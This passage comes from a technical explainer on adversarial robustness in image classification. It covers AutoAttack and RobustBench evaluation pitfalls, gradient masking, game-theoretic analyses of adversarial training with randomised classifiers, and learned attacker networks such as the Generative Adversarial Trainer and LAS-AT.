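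Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and don't regard it as the strongest possible attack.

### What the leaderboard accepts, and what it has exposed

RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack and excludes three kinds of model for which Croce and colleagues know of no reliable standard test. These exclusions closely follow the three kinds of broken gradient described in 2018.

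- **Zero gradients.** If the gradient is generally zero, gradient-based attacks have nothing to follow, and a substitute like BPDA has to suit the particular defence.
- **Randomness.** A randomised model can give the same picture different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs a new definition, and the noise in the gradients weakens standard attacks.
- **Optimisation while classifying.** Some models run a search of their own on each input, and computing a gradient through that search is very difficult or very expensive.

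Croce and colleagues admit that these rules may bias the leaderboard. Randomness, for example, can be useful. They prefer measuring robustness reliably to accepting every model, and say they will relax the rules if better tests appear.

Some of the models that RobustBench lists have almost no robustness. Manifold regularisation has a robust accuracy of 1.35%, Jacobian regularisation 0.26% and a clustering method called ClusTR 0.00%, although all three classify more than 90% of clean pictures correctly. Against the benchmark's attacks, they are hardly better than the undefended model at the bottom of the list.

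AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. On the k-winners model, robust accuracy was more than ten points lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks, a symptom of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result.

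The problem also affects entries at the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network that discards some of its internal features. Applied to the leading network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record. Under PGD adapted with BPDA, it scored 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the addition. A second MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below its base network's 71.07%. The apparent gain therefore came from making the network harder to attack with AutoAttack, and there is no sign that the operation protected any more images.

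In a similar case, a RobustBench entry that adds a block to an existing robust network had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once testers also transferred attacks computed on the original network. The RobustBench organisers therefore treat AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, invite outsiders to submit better attacks, and list the lowest known accuracy for each model.

### Planting weak examples on purpose

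Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it doesn't show how small a change would make the model misclassify the most vulnerable ones. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) proposes looking for such cases by planting them, an idea borrowed from privacy research, where auditors insert marked examples, called canaries, into the training data.

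The auditor first trains a reference model on the original data. For each training picture, let m be the gap between the score of the correct label and that of the runner-up. The auditor estimates the smallest gap an attacker could leave as

m − ε‖∇ₓm‖₁

which is the worst-case margin of the linear classifier from the previous section, used here as an approximation. The 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with the lowest values become canaries, and each gets the runner-up label in place of its own. The auditor then trains the defended model on the altered collection and picks out the canaries for which it has learned the false label. On these, a 20-step PGD attack searches for an allowed change that brings back the true label.

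With PGD training, the model learned 67.4% of the false labels, and the attack reversed 91.1% of those within 8/255 and 61% within half that budget. An ordinary attack on the same model succeeded on only 36.8% of the test pictures that the model had classified correctly. The reversal rate was 88.6% for MART, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples, and 64.3% for TRADES, although the three models' robust accuracies under PGD were all between 49% and 53%. No attack violated the proven guarantees of two other defences, but those guarantees covered much smaller changes for canaries than for ordinary pictures.

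The gap between 91.1% and 36.8% is less alarming than it looks. Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an ordinary training picture of the same class and a similar estimated margin, which kept its original label. The model gave the runner-up label to 23.8% of these pictures, and the attack restored the true label for 99.2% of them, with smaller changes on average (2.8/255, compared with 3.9/255 for canaries). The weakness therefore exists without the planted labels, which make the model give the wrong label more often and so provide the auditor with more cases to test.

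The two success rates also measure different things, because an ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while the audit turns a wrong answer into a right one, on pictures chosen because they lie near a boundary. The audit's rates are hard to compare across defences, since TRADES learned 98% of its false labels and PGD training only 67%, so the rates cover different sets of pictures. Auditing a finished model this way also requires training it again, because the canaries have to be in the training data.

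### What a sound evaluation includes

A sound evaluation starts with a testable claim that specifies the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. The tester then runs AutoAttack, checks for symptoms of gradient masking, and tries transferred attacks if the model builds on an existing model. Once the designers have fixed every detail of the defence, someone has to attack its unusual features. Athalye and colleagues add that artificial limits on the attacker's computing time are meaningless, because a defence that only makes attacks ten times slower is no more robust.

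The tester must also combine attacks picture by picture, counting a picture as a success only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If one attack fools the model on 50 of 100 pictures and another fools it on the other 50, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

An estimate of robust accuracy based on attacks can hold up well against stronger attacks. Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and AutoAttack lowered it by only three percentage points. Still, only a proof can give a lower bound. RobustBench lists one model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.4 points, but the model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

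Even an exact robustness figure would apply only to the chosen threat model. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, some altered test pictures no longer fit their original labels, so part of the measured error may come from the labels rather than the model. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model is safe in use, where attackers aren't limited to small changes in pixel values.

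## In what sense is adversarial training a game, and does the game have a solution?

In adversarial training, a defender chooses the model's parameters and an attacker chooses a change to each input. The payoff is the average loss on the changed inputs, which the attacker tries to maximize and the defender tries to minimize, so the game is zero-sum. Whether it has a stable solution depends on who moves first and on whether the players may choose at random.

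### Who moves first

Game models of attacks on classifiers are older than the work on deep networks. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) traces them to the 2004 spam-filter paper by Dalvi and colleagues, and describes that paper's model as a simultaneous game, in which each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) reports that Brückner and Scheffer used a Stackelberg game in 2011, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds after seeing it. Most of the early work used linear classifiers, with spam as the main application.

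The min-max formula of adversarial training also sets the order of play. The defender chooses θ first, knowing that the attacker will see the model and then look for the best δ against it. This is a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader, and it matches the white-box threat model.

Gao and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium if the network's architecture is fixed, its weights are bounded and the loss is continuous. The equilibrium network solves the min-max problem. The proof shows that a best network exists but not how to find it, and gradient training may well end at a worse one.

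The order of moves matters because the player who moves last can adapt. If the attacker moved first, it would need altered pictures that work against any network the defender might train afterwards. Gao and colleagues showed that, for a finite training set, the equilibrium loss is at least as high when the defender moves first as in the simultaneous game with random choices, and at least as high in the simultaneous game as when the attacker moves first.

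### A game with two classifiers

Take a single picture, two classifiers and two perturbations that the budget allows:

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | wrong | right |
| Classifier B | right | wrong |

A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as always using classifier A. If the defender commits first, the attacker answers A with perturbation 1 and B with perturbation 2, so the worst-case error is 1 for either classifier. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the classifier that withstands the chosen perturbation, and the error is 0.

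A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here. The attacker's best response to A is perturbation 1, and the defender's best response to perturbation 1 is B. The attacker's best response to B is perturbation 2, and the defender's best response to perturbation 2 is A again.

Choosing at random ends this chase. Suppose the defender uses A with probability p and B otherwise. Perturbation 1 then succeeds with probability p and perturbation 2 with probability 1 − p. The attacker picks whichever is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best with p = 1/2. This cuts the worst-case error from 1 to 1/2, even if the attacker knows p.

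If the attacker also tosses a fair coin, the error is 1/2 whatever the defender does, so neither player gains by changing strategy. The two coin tosses are mixed strategies, meaning random choices with fixed probabilities, and together they form a Nash equilibrium. The order of play no longer matters, because either player can announce these probabilities without helping the other. But if the attacker sees how the defender's coin lands before choosing, she faces a known classifier again and the error returns to 1.

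Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) construct a small classification problem that contains this game in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Half of the data lies at 0 on a line and has the label −1. A quarter lies at −1 and a quarter at +1, both with the label +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The first classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the second only to the right of +1/2.

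The attacker and defender play the two-classifier game on the points at 0, since moving those points left fools the first classifier and moving them right fools the second. The attacker can make both classifiers wrong on all the other points by moving them to 0, where both answer −1. The overall error is therefore 1 for either classifier alone and 3/4 for a fair mixture. A classifier that always answers −1 has an error of only 1/2, so mixing these two is worthwhile only if the defender has no such alternative.

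### Do randomised classifiers help?

Pinot and colleagues looked for a pure equilibrium in a game where the defender may use any continuous decision function and the attacker incurs a small penalty. The penalty grows with either the share of points she moves or the average distance she moves them. They added it because an attacker without a penalty may make pointless changes. With two bell-shaped classes, for example, there is a trivial equilibrium in which she pushes every point as far as possible towards the boundary and the defender's best boundary stays where it was.

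With the penalty, the attacker moves only points that she can get misclassified. Suppose the penalty grows with the share of points she moves. She then moves every point of one class that is close enough to the boundary across it. The strip those points leave still contains a few points of the other class, so the defender gains by assigning the strip to that class. This moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best. Pinot and colleagues proved that this always happens, so the penalised game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

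They conclude that no deterministic classifier can be optimally robust against every attack. This doesn't follow if the attacker moves second. The two-classifier game has no pure equilibrium either, but A is still as good as any single classifier the defender can commit to.

Their second theorem supports randomisation more directly. For any single classifier, they construct a mixture with a lower worst-case payoff for the penalised attacker. The mixture usually applies the original classifier and sometimes a second one, which is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. An attack that succeeds against one tends to fail against the other.

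To test the idea, they trained one network on PGD attacks, then used ordinary training for a second network on pictures altered to fool the first. The mixture used the second network 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it classified 55% of pictures correctly under a 100-step PGD attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered pictures, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network.

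These numbers suggest that the attack was too weak. An attacker could simply ignore the second network and attack the first, which should reduce the first one's accuracy to about 42% if it is as vulnerable as the single network. Even if the second network then got every altered picture right, the mixture's accuracy would be at most

0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%

which is below the reported 55%. For the largest l2 budget in the experiment, the same calculation gives a limit of 48%, and the reported accuracy is 53%. At least part of the apparent gain therefore comes from attacks that failed to find the mixture's weak points.

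Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomise. Meunier and colleagues proved that at least an approximate one does. For any positive tolerance, there is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain more than that amount by changing strategy alone. Their proof requires a loss that is never negative, has an upper limit, and doesn't suddenly drop at a single input below its values at nearby inputs. The error rate of a network with continuous outputs meets these conditions if ties count as errors. Cross-entropy has no upper limit unless the predicted probability of the correct label stays above some positive minimum.

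An exact equilibrium exists under further conditions, such as when the defender randomizes over a finite list of classifiers. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the existence result to a slightly different version of the game.

To compute the mixture in practice, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reduces the game to a finite table of known attacks and defences, like the one above but larger. Linear programming solves such a table efficiently, but the solution is an equilibrium only against the listed attacks.

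Meunier and colleagues instead trained up to four networks together on CIFAR-10, each against attacks on the whole mixture. They tested the mixtures with an adapted form of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Under this attack, the mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate than a single network, and they lost no accuracy on clean images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They reported only the better of two runs for each setting, and wrote that it is hard to draw precise conclusions from experiments that need so much computation.

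Gao and colleagues also object that practitioners use one network with a fixed architecture rather than drawing from a probability distribution over networks. Meunier and colleagues themselves show that an optimal deterministic classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart, and say that nobody yet knows exactly when randomisation is necessary. A mixture also protects less if the attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%.

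### A linear game that training fails to solve

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a game that has a pure equilibrium and showed that adversarial training can still fail to reach it. The defender trains a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1. Given the label y, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on large weights. The attacker has an l-infinity budget of ε.

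A feature is non-robust if its average is no larger than the budget, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its connection with the label. Take μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and suppose that each player in turn makes the best possible response to the other's last move:

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, since it is higher on average for the label +1.
2. The attacker lowers it by 0.02 for inputs with the label +1 and raises it by 0.02 for those with the label −1. The average for the label +1 is now −0.01.
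3. On the altered data the feature points the other way, so the defender gives it a negative weight.
4. The attacker reverses direction, and the average for the label +1 becomes +0.03.
5. The defender makes the weight positive again.

Balcan and colleagues proved that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep the same sign from one round to the next. If the data contain enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier keeps relying on them and its weights never converge.

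At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average, here 0.01, and leaves the rest of her budget unused. The feature then carries no information about the label, so the defender gives it a weight of zero. Changing the feature now has no effect on the loss, so the attacker has no reason to do anything else. Several attacks can be part of an equilibrium, but the classifier is the same in every case and ignores the non-robust features.

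This is compatible with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues. The equilibrium attack changes features that the classifier ignores, and an attacker penalized for each change would leave those features unchanged.

The defender can reach this classifier by taking the attacker's reaction into account. A linear model has an exact formula for the worst-case loss, as logistic regression does, and minimising it directly puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. Balcan and colleagues compared this with training by alternating responses, using artificial data with one robust feature that agreed with the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust features that were very informative together. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation reached 70% on both, which is about the accuracy that the robust feature alone allows.

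After ten rounds of five gradient steps each, direct minimisation reached a robust accuracy of about 80% on handwritten 0s and 1s with a budget of 64/255, while alternating training reached about 20%. With only one step per round, the two methods were about equally robust, but alternating training lost about 10 points of robust accuracy with two steps and almost 20 with three. The failure therefore comes from fitting the model too closely to outdated attacks. The PGD training loop computes new attacks before every small update, so it is closer to the one-step case, which may be why it works much better in practice than the theorem on full responses would suggest.

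### Should both players use the same loss?

Adversarial training aims to reduce errors, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1 and gives no useful gradient. Both players therefore optimize a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender lowers that bound by minimizing it, but the attacker can raise the bound without causing more errors.

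An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. With ten labels, for example, one perturbation might leave the correct label with a probability of 11%, another label with 9% and the other eight with 10% each. The model still classifies the input correctly, with a loss of 2.21. A second perturbation might give the correct label 49% and a wrong one 51%, which makes the model misclassify the input with a loss of only 0.71. The attacker chooses the first perturbation because its loss is higher.

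Using a surrogate for both players can still leave a guarantee on robustness, although Robey and colleagues say that it "voids all guarantees". If the attacker really finds the highest cross-entropy, dividing its average by 0.69 gives an upper limit on the share of pictures she can get misclassified. This limit can be very loose. An average of 0.35 means that she can fool the model on at most about half of the pictures, but above 0.69 the limit exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

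Their alternative gives the players different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. For each wrong label, the attacker tries to maximise its score minus the score of the correct label. If she can make any of these gaps positive, the model misclassifies the picture, and if even the largest possible gap is negative, no allowed change can fool it. The algorithm, called BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

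1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong label.
2. Take gradient steps that raise that label's gap, projecting back into the allowed set after each one.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest gap.
4. Update the model to lower its cross-entropy on the picture altered in this way.

The defender needs a different objective because the gap is a poor training loss. Gao and colleagues used it for both players, and state that the network with the lowest average worst-case gap also has the highest robust accuracy of any network with the same architecture. Their proof holds only for the attacker. For example, one network might have worst-case gaps of −1 and −1 on two pictures, and another −10 and +1. The second has the lower average (−4.5 rather than −1), but it misclassifies the picture with the gap of +1. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so a network trained with it gains little from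 extreme confidence on an easy picture.

Robey and colleagues trained a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. They tested each at its best point, chosen on separate validation pictures, and again at the end of training:

| Training | Clean, best | PGD, 40 steps: best | PGD, 40 steps: end | AutoPGD: best | AutoPGD: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
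| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.8% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 48.4% | 41.6% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At its best point in training, ten-step BETA is about as robust as PGD training, and it largely avoids robust overfitting, the loss of robustness late in training. But BETA needs more computation, since on CIFAR-10 it follows a gradient for each of the nine wrong labels at every step, while PGD follows only one gradient. The tests on the trained networks are also weaker than full AutoAttack. For the PGD-trained network at the end of training, accuracy was higher under AutoPGD than under plain PGD, although AutoPGD should be the stronger attack, so some of these figures overestimate robustness.

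BETA can also be used to test a model's robustness. On nine leading models from RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies that differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. The targeted version of AutoPGD, already part of AutoAttack, did as well or very slightly better with the same number of steps. These results support the argument that an attacker should aim at a particular wrong label, but BETA isn't a stronger attack than the existing ones.

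### Games between training batches

More recently, *AT-Field* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has instead treated the training examples as the players. Each example's objective is to lower the loss of its own batch by changing the shared parameters. Examples in the same batch share an objective, a case that gradient descent handles well. This is a potential game, in which a single function tracks what every player gains from a change.

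If two pictures have similar features in the network but different labels, training on one tends to lower the probability of the correct label for the other. When the pictures are in different batches, an update on one batch can partly undo the last update on the other, and Xu and colleagues argue that training may cycle as a result. They expect this more often in adversarial training, because an attack moves a picture towards the features of another class.

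Their remedy, AT-Field, brings such pictures together. Every 100 steps it stores the network's features for all clean training pictures. For each altered picture in a batch, it finds the clean one with the most similar features and adds that picture's loss to the total with a weight of 0.1. The main experiments added AT-Field to TDAT, a method that trains on cheap one-step attacks:

| Data and method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
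|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TDAT | 82.25% | 55.90% | 48.33% |
| CIFAR-10, with AT-Field | 83.07% | 56.73% | 48.58% |
| CIFAR-100, TDAT | 57.32% | 33.06% | 26.61% |
| CIFAR-100, with AT-Field | 59.41% | 33.89% | 26.51% |

The gains are mostly in clean accuracy, and the differences under AutoAttack are tiny. With a weight of 0.5 on the matched pictures, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 87.84% but robust accuracy fell to 40.54%. AT-Field adds 20% to 50% overhead to training. Choosing the clean pictures at random, or using the least similar ones, brought results back to about the baseline, so the matching seems to matter.

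The cycle explanation is less well supported. Xu and colleagues derive the cycles from their theory and don't measure them directly. All batches change the same parameters, and the sum of their losses is still a single function that training can lower. Gradients from different batches also conflict in ordinary training, where smaller steps average out the conflict. The theory applies to similar pictures with different labels, but the matching procedure doesn't check that the labels differ.

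### Attackers with costs and aims of their own

The attacker moves after the defender, because otherwise the defender could adapt to her attack. This is why the PGD loop computes fresh attacks for each batch and why testers design adaptive attacks only after the defence is final.

The equilibrium results leave out much of what determines robustness in practice. They assume that each player finds the best response, while PGD finds only a good attack and gradient descent only a reasonably good network. An equilibrium on the training images also doesn't guarantee the same robustness on new ones. And in a zero-sum game the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most, whereas many people who manipulate classifiers want one particular answer and are worse off for each change they have to make to get it.

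Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study people who alter their details to get a favourable decision, such as loan applicants seeking approval. Everyone wants the positive label, but nobody makes a change that costs more than it gains them. The bank announces a mixture, which is a set of classifiers with a probability for each, and draws one at random for each decision. Applicants therefore know the probabilities but not which classifier will be used. The best mixture can't do worse than the best single classifier, because always using that classifier is an allowed mixture.

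In experiments on three tabular datasets, a random mixture of two decision trees, each used half the time, beat the best single tree when changes were moderately hard to make. Adding more trees helped little. Keeping a fixed classifier secret could work even better if applicants acted alone, but that advantage disappeared once they pooled a few observations. The mixture kept its advantage because knowing past decisions doesn't help applicants predict which tree will be drawn next.

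## Can a second network learn to play the attacker?

PGD attacks every training picture from scratch, so nothing it finds on one picture helps with the next. A learned attacker replaces this search, or part of it, with a second neural network that trains alongside the classifier. The network uses the same weights for every picture, so it can learn patterns that recur in successful attacks. It can also produce a perturbation in a single run, where PGD might need ten gradient steps.

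*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) trained networks to output adversarial examples. These were more varied than the examples from gradient attacks, and the paper suggested that this variety could help adversarial training. Two months later, *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) trained an attacking network and a classifier against each other.

### Altering real pictures, not inventing new ones

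Lee and his co-authors took the idea of two competing networks from the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN's generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial picture. Its opponent, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a picture is real. In the Generative Adversarial Trainer, G instead turns a gradient Δ into a perturbation of a real picture x, and its opponent is an ordinary classifier. Here F(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and c is a constant:

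| | GAN | Generative Adversarial Trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Generator minimises | average of log(1 − D(G(z))) | average of F(x + G(Δ)) + c‖G(Δ)‖₂² |
| Opponent | maximises average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))) | minimises average of ½ℓ(x, y) + ½ℓ(x + G(Δ), y) |
| Generator succeeds if | its picture passes for real | the classifier mislabels a real picture |
| Usually kept after training | the generator | the classifier |

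The attacker does not need to imitate the data, because it starts from a real picture and the size penalty keeps the result close to that picture. *Rob GAN* (2019) combines a generator that makes artificial pictures with a separate attacker that perturbs real ones.

### A trainer that reads gradients

Each round of training with the Generative Adversarial Trainer runs as follows:

1. For every picture in a batch, compute Δ, the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to the pixels.
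2. Feed Δ to the trainer, a small network of eight convolutional layers, which outputs a perturbation.
3. Adjust the trainer's weights to lower the correct label's probability on the altered pictures while keeping the perturbations small.
4. Draw a new batch, alter it with the updated trainer, and adjust the classifier to lower its loss on the clean and altered pictures.

The constant c replaces a fixed budget. The trainer makes huge changes if c is too low and none if c is too high. In between, the size of the change can vary from picture to picture. Lee and colleagues think this helps, because some pictures are much easier to attack than others.

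On CIFAR-10, the method raised the clean accuracy of a deliberately small network from 77.5% to 80.3%, averaged over 50 runs. Training on one-step gradient attacks reached 78.1%, and dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by switching off random units, reached 78.5%. On CIFAR-100, the method raised clean accuracy from 44.3% to 50.4%.

The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Lee and colleagues tested only against one-step attacks. Networks trained with FGSM can also withstand these attacks without being robust to PGD. Training took three to four times as long as with one-step gradient attacks, and both networks needed careful tuning. The trainer's learning rate was a thousand times lower than the classifier's.

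### What the gradient contributes

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, compared attackers that receive different information. One saw only the picture. Another saw the picture and the gradient of the classifier's loss. A third applied the same network twice, with a fresh gradient for the second run. Their budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, on CIFAR-10:

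| Attacker in training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | not given | 1,311 |
| Network, picture only | 94.5% | 0.01% | not given | 294 |
| Network, picture and gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 47.7% | 618 |
| The same, applied twice | 85.4% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 805 |

The linear ship-and-truck classifier shows why the gradient matters so much. The best attack on it moves each of the picture's 3,072 values according to the sign of its weight. An attacker that receives only the picture has to store all these signs in its own weights and relearn them whenever the classifier changes. Until it has relearned them, some of its changes to the picture help the classifier. An attacker that also receives the gradient can read the signs directly from it. In a deep network, the best direction also differs from picture to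 picture, so an attacker without the gradient has even more to store.

Learned attackers that were given gradients were strong for the little computation they used. Against the classifiers they had trained with, they reduced accuracy to 49.7% with one gradient and 52.7% with two. Both figures are lower than the accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, though slightly higher than under 100 steps. Each attacker had trained only against the classifier it was tested on here, so it should do best on this test.

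The lead over PGD training is less certain. Jiang and colleagues took the 47.0% from earlier work instead of training that network themselves. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports a failed attempt to reproduce their results with the published settings. With that paper's own settings, their method reached 48.6% under 20 steps of PGD and 47.1% under 100. Generators that learned a distribution of perturbations for each picture, instead of a single perturbation, reached about 52% and 51%.

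Jiang and colleagues also report 80.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a version that builds on adversarial interpolation training, which moves a picture's features towards those of another picture. That figure deserves little trust, because the original interpolation method's robust accuracy fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.5% when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack.

### Making the attacks varied

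A learned attacker can also produce repetitive perturbations. Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, argue that a generator that takes one image or its gradient as input may settle on a single subtle perturbation around that image, especially if it is trained only to raise cross-entropy. They also found that tanh, which many generators use to keep their output within the budget, pushes most values to the positive or negative limit, leaving little room for variety. A classifier can learn to resist such a narrow set of perturbations without becoming robust to others.

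Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, added randomness to the generator and let it build up its attack over several rounds:

1. Draw a short random code, which is a list of eight numbers in the published code for CIFAR-10.
2. Give the generator the picture, the gradient and the random code, and add its output to the picture.
3. Feed the altered picture back to the generator and repeat, for ten rounds in all.
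4. Update the generator to raise the classifier's loss, with an extra term that rewards it for producing different perturbations from different codes.
5. Update the classifier on the altered pictures.

RobustBench lists the resulting CIFAR-10 classifier at 78.91% clean and 34.95% robust accuracy, about nine points below the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison puts the generator method at a disadvantage because its classifier was a ResNet-20, a far smaller network. But size may not explain the whole gap, because a ResNet-32 trained with a modified loss is listed at 43.48%. The 34.95% figure may also be slightly too high, because Jang and colleagues note in their code that they chose when to stop training by looking at test performance.

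The two methods can be compared more closely on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3. The reported robust accuracy was 94.61% for training with the diverse generator and 89.62% for PGD training. Under AutoAttack, the order reversed, with 87.99% for the generator and 88.50% for PGD training. The generator's classifier stayed above 93% under the gradient-based attacks, and almost the entire drop came from the gradient-free Square Attack. Training with the generator therefore seems to have taught the classifier partly to mask its gradients.

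Baytaş and Deb's generator, which produces varied attacks without seeing gradients, did worse. It receives only 640 random numbers, not the picture, and is trained to push the classifier's internal features for altered pictures away from those for clean ones. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 94.2% accuracy on clean pictures and 80.0% under FGSM. Accuracy fell to 57.5% under 20 steps of PGD, 48.6% under 100 steps, and 27.5% under 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. The PGD-trained network in the same comparison kept 46.5% under that last attack.

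Generators may be more useful for defending against several kinds of attack at once. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) trained one for this purpose in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, because training directly on every kind of perturbation takes much more computation.

### Choosing how to attack

A second network can also leave the search to PGD and decide only how to run it. In the design of Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, a strategy network looks at each picture and picks three settings: a budget from 3/255 to 15/255, a step size from 1/255 to 6/255, and between 3 and 15 steps. One round works like this:

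1. The strategy network outputs a probability for each option, and the program draws one combination of settings per picture.
2. PGD attacks the classifier with these settings.
3. The program makes a trial update of the classifier on the altered pictures.
4. It measures the updated classifier's loss on clean pictures and on pictures altered by a standard ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255.
5. It computes a reward from these losses and updates the strategy network.
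6. The classifier trains on the altered pictures from step 2.

To save time, the program updates the strategy network only once for every 40 updates of the classifier. (The text of the paper puts this the other way round, but its training times fit only this order.)

The reward for a choice of settings is

R = ℓ(altered picture) − 2 · ℓ′(standard attack) − 4 · ℓ′(clean picture)

where ℓ is the classifier's loss before the trial update and ℓ′ its loss afterwards. Suppose a mild attack gives losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and a harsh one gives 2.5, 1.6 and 0.5. The harsh attack hurts the classifier more, but its reward is −2.7, compared with −2.0 for the mild one, because the classifier learns less from it. The strategy network therefore acts partly as a coach, and the game is not zero-sum, since the classifier minimises only the loss on the altered pictures.

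The strategy network can't learn through backpropagation alone, because choosing a number of steps is a discrete decision and the loss has no gradient with respect to it. Jia and colleagues instead use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that moves the network's weights in the direction R · ∇ log p(a), where R is the reward and p(a) is the probability the network gave to the chosen settings a. Over many draws, this shifts probability towards settings with higher rewards.

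At the start of training, the strategy network used budgets from the whole range. By the end, it mostly chose a few large ones. Earlier methods also moved from weak to strong attacks, but on a hand-designed schedule. On CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, the best of three such methods reached 49.9% accuracy, while LAS-AT reached 55.6%. A random search over the same settings also did worse than LAS-AT.

Jia and colleagues added their strategy network to three existing methods, including TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the classifier's weights as well as its inputs during training. All three used the same wide 34-layer network.

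| Base method | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean, with LAS-AT | AutoAttack, with LAS-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.17% | 51.69% | 86.23% | 53.58% |
| TRADES | 85.72% | 53.40% | 85.24% | 54.15% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 53.90% | 87.74% | 55.52% |

These are gains of 0.8 to 1.9 points under a strong test. The two coaching terms in the reward account for some of the gain. On a smaller network, robust accuracy was 49.06% when the reward included only the loss on altered pictures, and 49.89% with all three terms. But training that smaller network took 365 minutes instead of 261.

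LAS-AT's advantage over AWP is smaller on the RobustBench leaderboard, which lists LAS-AT at 56.26% and AWP on the same architecture at 56.17%. That AWP figure is more than two points higher than the one Jia and colleagues report. With a larger network, LAS-AT reaches 57.61%, compared with 57.14% for conventional adversarial training with carefully tuned settings. A better baseline can therefore remove most of the apparent benefit of a learned strategy.

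The gap between 34.95% for the diverse-attack generator and 57.61% for LAS-AT is weak evidence about which kind of learned attacker is better. The classifiers differ enormously in size, and LAS-AT still runs PGD on every picture, which avoids the generator's main weaknesses but loses the speed that made generators attractive. Zhao and colleagues describe a compromise in which a generator only refines a one-step perturbation, and a gradient attack continues from there.

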